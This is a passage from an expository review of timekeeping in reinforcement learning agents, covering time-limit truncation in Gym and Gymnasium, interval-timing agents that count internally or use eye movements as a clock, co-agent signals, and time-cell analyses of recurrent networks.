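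*Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit on other simulated robots. The improvement was largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the time limit more often. The paper describes the handling of time limits as an often overlooked or undocumented choice that affects the final policy.

### Old experience

Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them for later updates. A hidden time limit can make this stored experience misleading, because the steps at which episodes ran out of time reflect how the agent was behaving when it recorded them.

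Pardo and colleagues tested this on a maze-like grid from a 2017 study by Zhang and Sutton, who had found that a large buffer could badly slow learning. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and the episode is cut off after 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues first reproduced the slowdown across 30 seeds. They then let the learner bootstrap at the cut-off and changed nothing else. Learning became much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

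The step penalty is probably the reason. In a cell next to the goal, the last move brings a penalty of 1 and no more follow, so the target is −1. If a learner treats the time limit as an end, any cell where the agent runs out of time also gets a target of −1, as if it were next to the goal. An untrained agent creates many of these false targets across the grid. A large buffer keeps supplying them long after the agent has stopped running out of time, whereas a small one soon drops them.

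A false ending makes the agent overvalue a state if penalties lie ahead, and undervalue it if the rewards ahead are positive, as they are for a walking robot.

### Why the error often does little harm

Agents without a clock often do fairly well, partly because the time limit has little effect on their update targets. If the limit is 1,000 steps, at most one update in 1,000 treats it as an end. With a discount factor of 0.99, omitting the rewards after the limit has little influence on estimates more than a few hundred steps before it.

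The workshop paper gives another reason, which is that an agent picks an action by comparing its estimated value with those of the alternatives in the same state. If the hidden limit shifts all these estimates by the same amount, their order and the policy stay the same. In pole balancing, for instance, an action that keeps the pole upright can still look better than one that drops it, even if both estimates are too high near the end. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, however, the order does change. Four moves from the larger goal, the false estimate for walking is higher than the one for staying.

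Pardo and colleagues also say a recurrent network or a stack of recent observations may partly make up for a missing clock. They still recommend supplying the time directly, because it is simpler and makes it easier to see what the agent has learned.

### Terminated and truncated episodes

OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, was for years the most widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments, and it made this error easy to make. Each step returned a single flag, "done", that indicated whether the episode was over. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) handled the distinction correctly in July 2022. Four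 tutorials are a small sample, but newcomers were likely to copy their code.

Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the flag with two, and Gymnasium kept them. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, for example because the robot has fallen or reached its goal. "Truncated" means that something outside the task has stopped the episode, usually a time limit. The target in code then becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,\hat{v}(s').$$

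The developers rejected several designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because their authors would never have noticed the mistake.

An environment can set the wrong flag for the kind of limit its task has. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a limit that belongs to the task as termination and says that the agent must then observe the remaining time. But Gymnasium's standard time-limit component always reports truncation. If a designer used it to close the gate after step 10, a learner that followed the rule for truncated episodes would bootstrap past the closing and count future reward that the agent can never earn. The designer has to make the gate itself report termination.

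Even with the right flag, the learner also needs the episode's true last state. Training programs often run many copies of an environment in parallel and reset each one automatically. If the program passes on the first observation of the new episode as the last one of the old, the learner bootstraps from the wrong state. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways for Gymnasium to handle resets. In one of them, the true last observation is available only in a separate field. Towers notes that a programmer can ignore this field if they choose not to bootstrap at the time limit and accept the resulting error.

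Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) met this problem in *Bridging the Gap* when they trained simulated legged robots in 8,192 parallel environments. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. By default, their simulator supplied the state after the reset, so they changed it to keep the state before the reset and stored that state in the buffer. Storing the state's estimated value instead would have been simpler, but that value would have become outdated as the estimates and the policy changed.

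With this fix and several others, SAC matched or beat PPO on seven robots. Sabatini and colleagues list incorrect handling of time limits among the main causes of SAC's earlier failures in such simulators. They don't report a test of this fix alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

Other recent work also separates the two cases. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that computes returns on graphics processors, distinguishes three boundaries. At a termination, it sets the value of future rewards to zero. At a truncation, it uses an estimate of that value but excludes rewards from the next episode. The third boundary is the end of a batch of data, where the episode may continue.

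Elsewhere, textbooks and code distinguish time limits from real ends less consistently. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about the opposite mistake, bootstrapping after a real end, which it calls the most common bug in computing returns. Its sample code has a single "done" flag and tests that the target equals the immediate reward whenever the flag is set. If a programmer also sets this flag at time limits, the test passes the wrong target and rejects the correct one. In an undated question to the developers of CleanRL, a popular collection of learning programs, a user pointed out that its PPO code merged the flags for real ends and time limits into one.

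The length of the limit can also differ without anyone noticing. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. The three best versions differed significantly from one another in nine games. One of the three allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two stopped at 108,000. When all three had the same limit, the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games. In Atlantis, the average score of the version with longer episodes fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the other two. Longer episodes leave more time to score and also change the training data, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

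A false ending can act as an unintended reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert stops a robot's policy when it goes wrong, and the policy learns from these interventions. In one test, each stop counted as a termination and the reward for interventions was zero. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop cut off all later rewards. But this undermined the behaviour it had learned before, and its success rate collapsed.

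## Counting inside the network or using movement as a clock

Even with correct update targets, an agent without a clock input needs something that changes regularly as the steps pass to tell the time. It can keep this signal inside a recurrent network or create it by moving. Deverett and colleagues compared these two methods on their interval reproduction task, in which the agent measures a delay and then waits equally long.

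### The reproduction task

A trial begins when the agent looks at a cross in the centre of a simulated screen. The sample interval is the delay between the Ready and Set cues, which lasts 10 to 100 frames. The production interval is the agent's own wait, from Set until its gaze reaches the Go target. Each action is a small eye movement. An episode ends after 300 seconds or 50 trials, whichever comes first.

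The agent earns a reward if its production interval $t_p$ is close enough to the sample interval $t_s$:

$$|t_p - t_s| < d_s(\alpha + \beta t_s).$$

The base tolerance $\alpha$ is 8 frames. The term $\beta$ would allow larger errors on longer intervals, but Deverett and colleagues usually set it to zero. The difficulty factor $d_s$ starts each episode at 2.5, so the agent's error must at first be less than 20 frames. Once the agent has earned two rewards at that sample interval, $d_s$ falls to 1.5 and the error must be less than 12 frames. The limit tightens again after two more rewards.

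These margins are generous. An agent that ignored the sample and always waited 55 frames would be close enough for four of the ten intervals at the first setting, and always waiting 50 frames would work for three at the second. Each interval comes up about five times in a 50-trial episode, so even a perfect agent spends most of its trials at the two looser settings. The spread of an agent's waits is a better measure of its timing than its reward is.

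Both agents process the screen image with the same kind of network and pass the result to a controller with 128 units. The recurrent agent's controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. The other agent's controller is a feedforward network, which keeps no information from one step to the next, so that agent's policy is memoryless.

### A counter that rises and falls

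The recurrent agent reproduced all ten training intervals almost exactly. It also reproduced new intervals, both within and outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule instead of memorising ten durations.

To find out how the agent timed the interval, Deverett and colleagues reduced the 128 values of the LSTM's internal state to their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. This sum rises during the sample, from the Ready cue to the Set cue, then falls. It returns to its starting value when the agent has waited as long as the sample lasted. After a 40-frame sample, for example, it rises for 40 frames and falls for about 40.

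With a counter like this, the height of the sum at the Set cue already represents how long to wait, so the agent doesn't have to store the measured duration and compare a second count with it. Deverett and colleagues note that the curves closely resemble activity that earlier researchers recorded in the parietal cortex of monkeys during interval timing. Deverett and colleagues did not change the agent's activity to check whether its wait changed too, so their evidence for the counter is only correlational.

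The recurrent agent keeps its gaze near the centre during the sample interval, so it must measure the interval inside the network. After the Set cue, it moves its gaze steadily towards the target and arrives at the right time. Its gaze position then also indicates how much time has passed, so the internal counter may not be the only thing guiding the wait.

### A clock made of eye movements

The feedforward agent can't keep a count internally, and the screen doesn't change between the Ready and Set cues. It still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, and it did worse on untrained intervals. It also waited too long after the shortest samples and not long enough after the longest, so its waits were biased towards the middle of the range.

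The screen stays the same, but the agent's view depends on where it is looking. This gives it a clock, which works as follows:

1. When the Ready cue flashes, the agent begins to move its gaze away from the centre.
2. The cue disappears, but the view is now slightly different. The network has learned a further movement for this view, which leads to another view, and so on. The gaze follows much the same path in every trial.
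3. When the Set cue flashes, the network receives the cue together with the current view, which depends on how long the gaze has been moving. The agent leaves the first path at that point.
4. It follows a second path to the Go target. The point where it left the first path determines how long the rest of the journey takes.

If $x_t$ is the gaze position and $m(x_t)$ is the movement the agent has learned for that position, then

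$$x_{t+1} = x_t + m(x_t).$$

After $n$ steps from the same starting point, the position depends only on $n$. If the path never returns to an earlier position, each position corresponds to one elapsed time.

In a simplified example, gaze position can replace the recurrent agent's counter. The gaze moves one unit to the right per frame after the Ready cue, so if the Set cue comes after 40 frames, the gaze is 40 units out. It then moves up to a second row and goes back one unit per frame. When it is above its starting point, another 40 frames have passed and the agent looks at the target. The horizontal position holds the count, and the row shows whether the agent is measuring or reproducing the interval. With only one row, a gaze 30 units out would produce the same view in both phases, and a memoryless agent could not choose the right direction in both.

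Deverett and colleagues call this strategy "autostigmergy". In research on animal behaviour, stigmergy is coordination through changes that animals make to their shared environment. Here the agent changes what it sees by acting, and uses those changes as a memory.

A variation on the gate shows the limit of such a clock. The area inside the gate now has a row of ten different tiles, and the agent can move one tile per step while still earning its reward of 1. A memoryless policy can move forward on tiles 1 to 9 and leave from tile 10, which earns the full 9. With only five tiles, the agent reaches the end of the row at step 5. Turning back doesn't help, because a memoryless agent on tile 4 can't tell whether it is going forward or back. A deterministic agent can leave from tile 5 and earn 4. If it instead stays on that tile and leaves with a probability of one half at each step, it earns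 about 4.7 on average.

The clock also stops if something blocks the movement. If the agent had to keep its gaze on the centre during the sample, its view at the Set cue would be the same after 10 frames as after 100. Pushing its gaze further along the path would make it overestimate the time. A fixed gaze should matter less to the recurrent agent, which barely moves during the sample. These predictions follow from the mechanism, but Deverett and colleagues did not test them. Their results on untrained intervals are consistent with the mechanism, since a longer sample can take the gaze to positions for which the agent has not learned a suitable movement.

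### Errors that resemble those of animals

The pull towards the middle also appears in humans and monkeys on this kind of task. Deverett and colleagues fitted the feedforward agent's waits to a model from that research. In the model, an observer makes a noisy measurement $t_m$ of the sample, forms an estimate

$$t_e = \mathbb{E}[t_s \mid t_m],$$

and then produces a noisy wait based on the estimate. The estimate takes the range of possible samples into account. For example, if an observer measures 100 frames but knows that no sample is longer than 100, the best estimate is below 100, because the measurement may have been too high but cannot have been too low.

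The model approximately matched the agent's behaviour, including the pull towards the middle. The agent's waits also varied more for longer intervals. In animals, the standard deviation is often roughly proportional to the duration, a pattern known as scalar variability. The agent's standard deviation followed $a + bt_s^{0.7}$, so doubling the interval multiplied the second term by about 1.6 instead of 2.

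The match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Deverett and colleagues acknowledge that data often cannot determine the parameter values of such a model. The model also assumes that the observer remembers a measurement, which the feedforward agent cannot do because it has no memory.

### Frozen networks and short training segments

Changing the number of hidden units had little effect on either agent, so the feedforward agent's errors probably didn't occur because its network was too small. Three other recurrent designs also learned the task, though two showed some bias.

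In another variant, Deverett and colleagues set the LSTM's weights at random and never trained them. This agent learned the task as well as the original. The state of a random recurrent network still changes from step to step in a way that depends on earlier inputs, so it can contain information about elapsed time. The rest of the agent only has to learn to use that information. An untrained LSTM may not be enough for much longer waits.

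Deverett and colleagues normally trained the agents on segments of 100 steps. In another test, they split these segments into chunks of 10 steps when calculating the updates for the policy and value estimates. This had little effect on the recurrent agent but severely impaired the feedforward one. Training could still adjust the recurrent agent's network according to how earlier internal states affected later ones across all 100 steps, which was not possible for the feedforward agent.

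The feedforward agent's clock also depends on movements that bring no immediate reward. A movement just after the Ready cue is useful only because it makes a later view informative, and the reward may come 200 frames later. With 10-step chunks, credit for that movement has to pass back through many value estimates, which probably makes the path harder to learn.

### Rats that time with their bodies

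Deverett and colleagues compare the feedforward agent's strategy with the behaviour of rats in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). The rats earned a reward for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* says each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements to fill the gap. The time between presses approached 700 milliseconds after about 10,000 trials.

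Longer intervals can produce similar routines. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* describes a treadmill task in which a rat has to stay away from the front of the belt for at least seven seconds and then run forward to collect its reward. Cos, Rueda-Orozco and colleagues (2013) report in *Learning a sequence of motor responses to attain reward* that rats became good at a task of this kind by developing very stereotyped running trajectories.

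The moving treadmill gives the animal a clue about time even when the animal stands still. In *Sensory representations in the striatum provide a temporal reference for learning*, the belt was 80 cm long and moved at 22 cm per second. A rat that stopped at the front would reach the back after about 3.6 seconds. If it took just as long to run forward again, it would be back at the front after about 7.2 seconds without having counted. Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues claim more generally, in *Turning the body into a clock*, that simple, regular ways of interacting with the surroundings help an animal to time accurately.

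However, a regular movement may accompany timing without being the clock, because an internal process could both pace the movement and determine when the animal acts. The feedforward agent cannot have such a process, since its network keeps no internal state between steps. A rat has a memory, so its movements alone cannot show whether they are the clock. The tasks also differed, as the rats in the lever experiment produced one fixed interval, whereas the agent had to measure a new one on each trial.

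Other experiments make it harder for animals to use a route as a clock. The rats in *Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning* had to keep their snouts in a port for at least 1.5 seconds, and improved within a single session. In *Rats can estimate their timing accuracy* (2022), rats held down a lever for at least 3.2 seconds. The size of their error determined whether the reward came on the left or the right, and they mostly chose the correct side. They therefore had some information about how long they had held the lever, although small body movements could have contributed to it.

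*Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* found both timed movement in mice and neural activity that movement did not explain. The mice could run on a ball while they waited for a second odour. Many increased their running earlier when the expected delay was short, but some rarely moved. Animals can therefore use movement to help them time an interval, as the feedforward agent does, but unlike the agent, they also have other ways to do it.

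### A clock supplied by another learner

A memoryless agent can also get its timing from a second agent. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues studied this in *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022), using a simulated winter clearing with seven positions in a row. Standing in the sunbeam at the centre earns 0.5 heat points per step, and 6 heat points turn into one point of reward. From time to time a cold wind blows and removes all the agent's heat unless it is sheltering at one of the two ends. Either end is three steps from the centre, so the agent has to leave before the wind starts.

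The wind follows one of three schedules:

- **Fixed:** eight quiet steps alternate with two steps of wind.
- **Random:** the interval changes independently after each gust, within a range of 5 to 10 steps in the control experiments. Another passage in the paper gives 8 to 13.
- **Drift:** the interval changes by up to one step after each gust, and the changes accumulate.

On the fixed schedule, the agent needs 12 steps in the sun for one reward but has only eight quiet steps between gusts, so it has to carry heat through at least one gust. The best plan is to spend six steps in the sun, take shelter, return, and spend six more. The agent collects its reward just before the next gust, which does no damage because the agent has no heat left to lose. This earns one point every two cycles, or 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that took shelter from every gust would have only four steps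 in the sun per cycle and would earn about 33.

Without help, the agents earned no reward. They could see their heat, which rises with each step in the sun, so an agent could use it as a clock and leave whenever it reached 3. However, the agent would see the same position and the same heat on the way to shelter as on the way back, so a deterministic memoryless policy would have to choose the same direction in both cases.

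The second agent, which Pilarski and colleagues call the co-agent, supplies the missing information as a one-bit signal. It observes only whether the wind is blowing, and it has its own representation of time. One version predicts the number of steps until the next gust and switches the signal on when the prediction is 3 or lower. Another predicts the discounted amount of future wind and switches the signal on when the prediction exceeds 2.05. The main agent learns by trial and error how to respond to the signal. When the signal is correct, the main agent can distinguish the walk to shelter from the walk back.

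### Coarse and fine representations of time

The experiments compared four representations of time. Each one marks a single active slot in a list:

| Representation | How the active slot moves | Quiet steps that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bit cascade | One slot per step, restarting after each gust | None |
| Tile-coded trace | More and more slowly, restarting after each gust | Some of the later steps |
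| Oscillator | One slot per step, repeating with a fixed period | Steps one or more full periods apart |
| Bias unit | It does not move | All of them |

In the tile-coded trace, the slot after $t$ steps is the whole-number part of $N(1-e^{-at})$, where $N$ is the number of slots and $a$ sets the speed. With ten slots and $a = 0.6$, the first three steps fall into slots 4, 6 and 8, and the fourth through eighth all fall into slot 9. This is temporal aliasing, in which different times share one representation.

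On the fixed schedule, the co-agent's predictions became stable within about 500 steps, or 50 gusts. The oscillator worked as well as the bit cascade on this schedule because its period matched the wind's. On the other two schedules, the oscillator no longer matched the timing of the gusts and was useless, while the bit cascade restarted after each gust and stayed useful. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) found in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* that the main agent took longer to learn than the co-agent, and began to earn rewards after 200 to 600 episodes. In the best cases, it did about as well as it did with a co-agent that knew exactly when the next gust would come.

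Even the bias unit could work, although its representation contains no information about time. Its prediction depends on a weight that the co-agent updates at every step. In the countdown version, this weight rises while the air is calm and falls when the wind blows, so the prediction runs backwards. The main agent can still learn what the signal means. The co-agent's learning acts as the clock, and the signal would stop changing if that learning stopped.

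How well this clock worked depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.1, the bias unit was competitive with the other representations on all three schedules. At 0.01, its countdown version earned almost nothing. The version that predicted the amount of wind did better on the fixed schedule, earning about 30 points per episode, close to the 33 for sheltering from every gust, but it earned almost nothing on the other two.

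Timing became unnecessary when a reward required 4 heat points instead of 6, because an agent could earn a reward by staying in the sun during the eight quiet steps of the fixed schedule. Agents without a co-agent learned to do this. Agents with a perfect warning signal did worse, probably because, as Pilarski and colleagues suggest, they had to learn to ignore it.

The main agent generally did better with less aliasing. It earned more reward on the fixed schedule with a co-agent that used a bit cascade than with one that used a tile-coded trace, and similar rewards on the other two schedules. A person responded differently in a virtual-reality version of the clearing, where gusts came about 20 seconds apart and a vibrating hand controller delivered the co-agent's signal. The participant relied more on the tile-coded trace and usually waited for its signal before leaving the sun. With the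 bit cascade, they more often left before the signal came.

The tile-coded trace learned faster because one slot covered several late moments, so a single gust could correct the prediction for all of them. The bit cascade had to learn each moment separately. On the fixed schedule, the trace gave useful warnings after the second gust, and the bit cascade only after the sixth or seventh. Each trial lasted five minutes, or about 15 gusts, and the co-agent started from scratch every time, so a slow learner was of little use for much of the trial, even if its predictions eventually became more accurate. The machine agents trained for 5,000 episodes, which was more than long enough to benefit from the greater accuracy.

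The human result comes from one participant, who belonged to the research team and knew the task well. Over 90 trials, the choice of co-agent made no statistically significant difference to the number of points. On the fixed schedule, the wind caught the participant less often with either co-agent than without one. In written notes, the participant described counting as tiring and mentioned using the signal to check a mental count.

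Pilarski and colleagues also consider replacing the co-agent with a recurrent network inside the main agent. They cite a 2021 study by Rafiee and colleagues in which recurrent networks had to predict an event that followed a cue after a delay, with no signals in between. The networks predicted the event accurately after short delays but failed after longer ones, even when training traced the effects of steps further back in time.

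## What recurrent networks do while they keep time

A recurrent network can keep time only if its internal state changes in a repeatable way from step to step and the agent's choice of action depends on that change. In artificial networks and animal brains, researchers have found three patterns of activity that could serve as a clock: ramps, oscillations, and sequences of units that peak one after another. Finding such a pattern is easier than showing that the agent uses it.

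### Ramps, oscillations and sequences

A ramp is a unit whose activity rises or falls steadily. At the gate, a single unit could start at 0 and follow the rule

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + 0.1,$$

and the agent could leave as soon as $h_t$ exceeds 0.95. The unit's activity is 0.9 at step 9, so the agent stays. It is 1.0 at step 10, so the agent leaves with the full reward of 9.

The slope has to be accurate. If the unit gains 0.11 per step, it reaches 0.99 at step 9, and the agent leaves one step early with a reward of 8. If it gains 0.09, it reaches only 0.90 by step 10, so the agent is still inside when the gate shuts and ends with −10.

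Long intervals are harder to time if the unit loses some of its activity at each step. Under the rule $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1$, its activity after $t$ steps is $1 - 0.9^t$. The activity rises by 0.09 between steps 1 and 2, by 0.04 between steps 9 and 10, and by only 0.000003 between steps 99 and 100, where even slight noise would hide the difference.

An oscillating unit's activity rises and falls with a fixed period. If the activity is $\cos(2\pi t/4)$, it takes the values 0, −1, 0 and 1 on successive steps. An agent that acts whenever the value exceeds 0.5 then acts on every fourth step without resetting anything. As with any phase clock, the agent can't tell from one oscillation how many cycles have passed, but several oscillations together can measure longer times. If units with periods of two and five steps start at their peaks together, they next peak together at step 10, when the agent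 should leave the gate. The striatal beat frequency model, a theory of timing in the brain, relies on such coincidences.

In a sequence, units become active one after another, each for a short time, as in the bit cascade of the Frost Hollow experiments. An agent with ten such units could leave when the tenth becomes active. Neuroscientists call neurons that fire at particular moments in an interval "time cells".

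### An agent with a four-frame rhythm

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* describes an agent trained to mark every fourth frame of a 20-frame video. It earns 1 for each correct mark and loses 1 for each wrong or missed one. After training, most of the 256 units in the agent's LSTM oscillated with a period of four frames, as did the first principal component of their activity, which captured 56% of the variation. Agents that learned to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed oscillations that matched those intervals.

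The trained agent also scored 5.00 on a blank video and 4.35 on a video of random frames. Every frame of a blank video looks the same, so only the agent's internal state can distinguish the fourth frame from the third. This is strong evidence that the network keeps time internally.

It is less certain that the oscillation keeps time. The network chooses its action from a weighted sum of the units' activity. The units with the largest weights for marking an interval oscillate strongly and peak on every fourth frame, so they directly push the agent towards marking at the right moment. But a ramp that reset after every mark would also repeat every four frames, so the rhythm alone does not show what sustains it. The study did not disrupt the oscillating units to test whether the timing of the marks would change.

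In another version of the task, a red frame signaled when to start timing. The units oscillated weakly and at other frequencies before this cue, and strongly and close to the target frequency after it, which links the rhythm to the timing task.

Agents trained from the start on a blank video, a constant image or random frames never learned the task, even though the original agent could perform it on all three. The paper concludes that an agent needs a coherent video to develop its clock but not to run it. One possible reason is that an untrained network's state soon settles when its input never changes, which makes the time steps hard to tell apart, but this would not explain the failure on random frames.

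The paper also compares the agent with the striatal beat frequency model, but the two are only loosely similar. In that model, each neuron keeps its own frequency, and the brain detects when the neurons peak together. The agent's units instead change their frequency to match the target.

### Time cells in a task without timing

In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) trained 50 agents on each of two tasks. In the first, two stimuli appear one after the other, each for 10 to 40 steps, and the agent has to choose the longer one. In the second, the agent sees a stimulus on the left or right, waits 40 steps and then has to choose the other side. The second task requires memory but no timing, because the choice appears automatically at the end of the delay.

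Lin and colleagues classified each agent's 128 recurrent units using criteria from neuroscience. A unit counted as a time cell if its average activity carried significantly more information about elapsed time than shuffled versions of that activity. It counted as a ramping cell if its activity closely followed a straight line. Both labels also required activity to be consistent across trials, and a unit could have both.

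Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both the duration task and the memory task. Almost all units already qualified as time cells before training, so time cells alone are not evidence that a network has learned to keep time. Units can meet the criteria if the network's state changes in the same way after the start of every trial. Ramping cells are better evidence, because untrained networks had none and the duration task produced more of them than the memory task.

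Lin and colleagues attribute the ramps in the memory task to the agent's estimate of future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is $n$ steps away is worth $0.99^n$ now, so its value rises from 0.67 at the start of a 40-step delay to 1 at the end. To estimate this value correctly, a network has to track how much of the delay has passed, even if none of its actions depend on the elapsed time.

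To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues gave agents separate recurrent networks for estimating value and choosing actions. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network developed time cells and ramping cells, while the action network oscillated and had almost no ramping cells. Because the researchers changed the agents' design instead of only observing their activity, this is fairly good evidence that learning to estimate value causes the ramps. The agent with the four-frame rhythm also had separate networks, and its oscillation was in the action network.

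After training, the agent no longer needs the value estimate to choose its actions, so a ramp in a separate value network can track time accurately without influencing the agent's behaviour.

### Disabling the units

Lin and colleagues also disabled units in trained agents that used a single recurrent network. In one test, they held a group of units at zero throughout the trial. This also changed the activity of the remaining units, so it could disturb the clock itself. In the other test, they let the network run normally and set the chosen units to zero only in the copy of its activity that went to the output layers, which disturbed only the timing signal those layers received.

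In both tasks, it made no difference whether Lin and colleagues disabled time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units. Disabling more units made performance worse in both tests, but it took many more units to cause a drop when only the output was affected. Time cells and ramping cells therefore seem to matter largely because they help sustain the whole network's activity.

Unlike recordings of activity, these tests show that the units affect behaviour. But they are weaker evidence that time cells have no special role. Lin and colleagues note that a much higher share of units met the criteria in their agents than in animal brains. A randomly chosen group would therefore probably include many time cells too.

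In another version of the memory task, the agent could move during the delay. Some units still appeared to be time cells, but the network carried significant information only about the agent's location. If an agent takes nearly the same route on every trial, a unit that responds to a particular place will also peak at about the same time. The agent's timing may then depend on its movement, as it did in the feedforward agent of Deverett and colleagues.

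An earlier paper by the same group made a stronger claim. Huang, Lin and Richards (2022), in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, trained four agents on the duration task and concluded that time cells do not directly contribute to judging duration. They gave three reasons:

- Units peaked at the same number of steps after a stimulus began, however long it lasted.
- A decoder, a separate program that estimates elapsed time from the units' activity, was about as accurate when the agent chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.
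- Units also peaked in sequence during the delay between the two stimuli, when the agent did not need to measure time.

All three observations are compatible with an agent that uses its time cells. One would expect the first from a stopwatch. Ten steps into a stimulus, the agent has received the same input whether the stimulus is about to end or will last another 30 steps, so the network cannot adjust its activity to the total duration.

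The second observation could occur if the agent measured both stimuli correctly but compared them incorrectly. Suppose the stimuli last 30 and 35 steps, but the agent's memory of the first drifts to 36 during the second. The agent then chooses wrongly even though its clock is accurate. The third observation shows that a network can keep time when its task doesn't require it, but the network could still use the same clock in tasks that require timing.

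Huang and colleagues did not disable any units, so their evidence is correlational. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to shift the network's state to where it normally is five steps later and check whether the agent then acts five steps early.

### Waiting for the oven

If an agent waits when it doesn't have to, that can also be evidence of a clock. Pednekar and colleagues tested this in Chronocooked with the oven that releases the soup at any time from the target duration onward. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the soup, and the episode lasts at most 200 steps.

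The study compared three types of network, all trained with PPO. One had no recurrence, one used an LSTM, and one used a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a simpler design closer to biological neurons. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 units. The target durations were 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps, with four training runs for each combination of network and target.

Trying the oven at every step earns the full reward, so waiting can at best match it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits one step too long loses 1% of the reward's value.

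The first oven check is the step at which the agent starts trying the oven continuously, and it measures how long the agent waits. With a target of 12, an agent that tries the oven at every step from 10 to 12 has a first check of 10. The table shows the average first check for the non-recurrent network and the larger recurrent ones.

| Target duration | No recurrence | CTRNN, 125 units | CTRNN, 256 units | LSTM, 125 units | LSTM, 256 units |
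|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 23.7 |

The larger LSTMs began trying the oven within about a step of the target. The larger CTRNNs also waited, but started up to seven steps earlier. The non-recurrent network checked the oven almost from the start at every target. The 8-unit networks were erratic. For example, the 8-unit CTRNN began at once for targets of 4 and 6 steps, and none of its runs learned to deliver soup with a target of 24.

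Waiting earns no extra reward, so it is surprising that any agent waited. State aliasing, where different situations look the same to an agent, may explain why some agents waited and others didn't. A non-recurrent agent standing at the oven gets the same observation at step 1 as at step 12, so training that makes it more likely to try the oven at step 12 also makes it more likely to try at step 1. A recurrent network can be in a different state at each step, so training can encourage an attempt at step 12 without affecting step 1.

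The agent could still use its movements as a clock. To check this, Pednekar and colleagues counted the different action sequences that an agent used while the oven was on, across several starting positions. They interpret a single fixed sequence as a sign that the agent times by moving, and many sequences as a sign that it times internally. The larger recurrent networks used many sequences, while the non-recurrent network used only a few. This suggests that the larger recurrent networks timed internally but doesn't prove it, because an agent that times by moving could use a different routine from each starting position, such as moving up and down from one and left and right from another.

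Pednekar and colleagues also checked whether the agents' waits showed scalar variability, as animals' waits often do. They tested whether the average wait rose with the target and stayed close to it, whether the standard deviation rose with the average, and whether the ratio between the two stayed constant.

No network met all three criteria. With 256 units, the LSTM's standard deviation fell from 17% of its average wait at a target of 4 to 9% at a target of 24. With 125 units, this ratio showed no significant trend, but the agent started significantly too early at targets of 6 and 24. Pednekar and colleagues caution that the lack of a significant trend does not prove that a ratio is constant.

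### Several durations and exact timing

Pednekar and colleagues also trained agents on the version of the task that rewards taking the soup out at the right moment. The oven's visible state, like a coloured light, indicated which duration applied. They added a new duration each time the agent performed well enough, up to a total of five, and stopped training after 1.75 million steps.

The easier variant accepts a range of steps. With durations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, an agent timing 8 steps can take the soup out after step 6 and up to step 8. With all five durations, 83% of CTRNN runs reached the required performance, compared with 42% of LSTM runs. The non-recurrent network managed only one duration. It didn't need a clock for that, because the range for the shortest duration starts at zero, so the agent can take the soup out immediately.

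The ranking reversed when the agent had to act on an exact step. No CTRNN run learned even one duration, but 63% of the LSTM runs got past the first, and some learned two, three or four. A state that changes smoothly, like the leaky ramp, could explain the CTRNN's results, because it separates broad stretches of time more easily than neighbouring steps. But Pednekar and colleagues did not analyse the networks' internal activity, so the cause is unknown.

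Two runs of the 8-unit LSTM got furthest in the exact variant, reaching the stage with five durations. These small networks used fewer distinct action sequences than the larger ones. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that a fixed routine of movements may be more reliable for exact timing than an internal clock, but call this preliminary because it rests on only two runs.

The agents did not seem to learn a general rule they could easily extend to new durations. In the easier variant, neither the third nor the fourth duration took significantly more training than the one before it. But in runs that learned the fifth, it took a median of 20 times as many steps as the fourth for CTRNNs and 33 times as many for LSTMs.

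### Short or long

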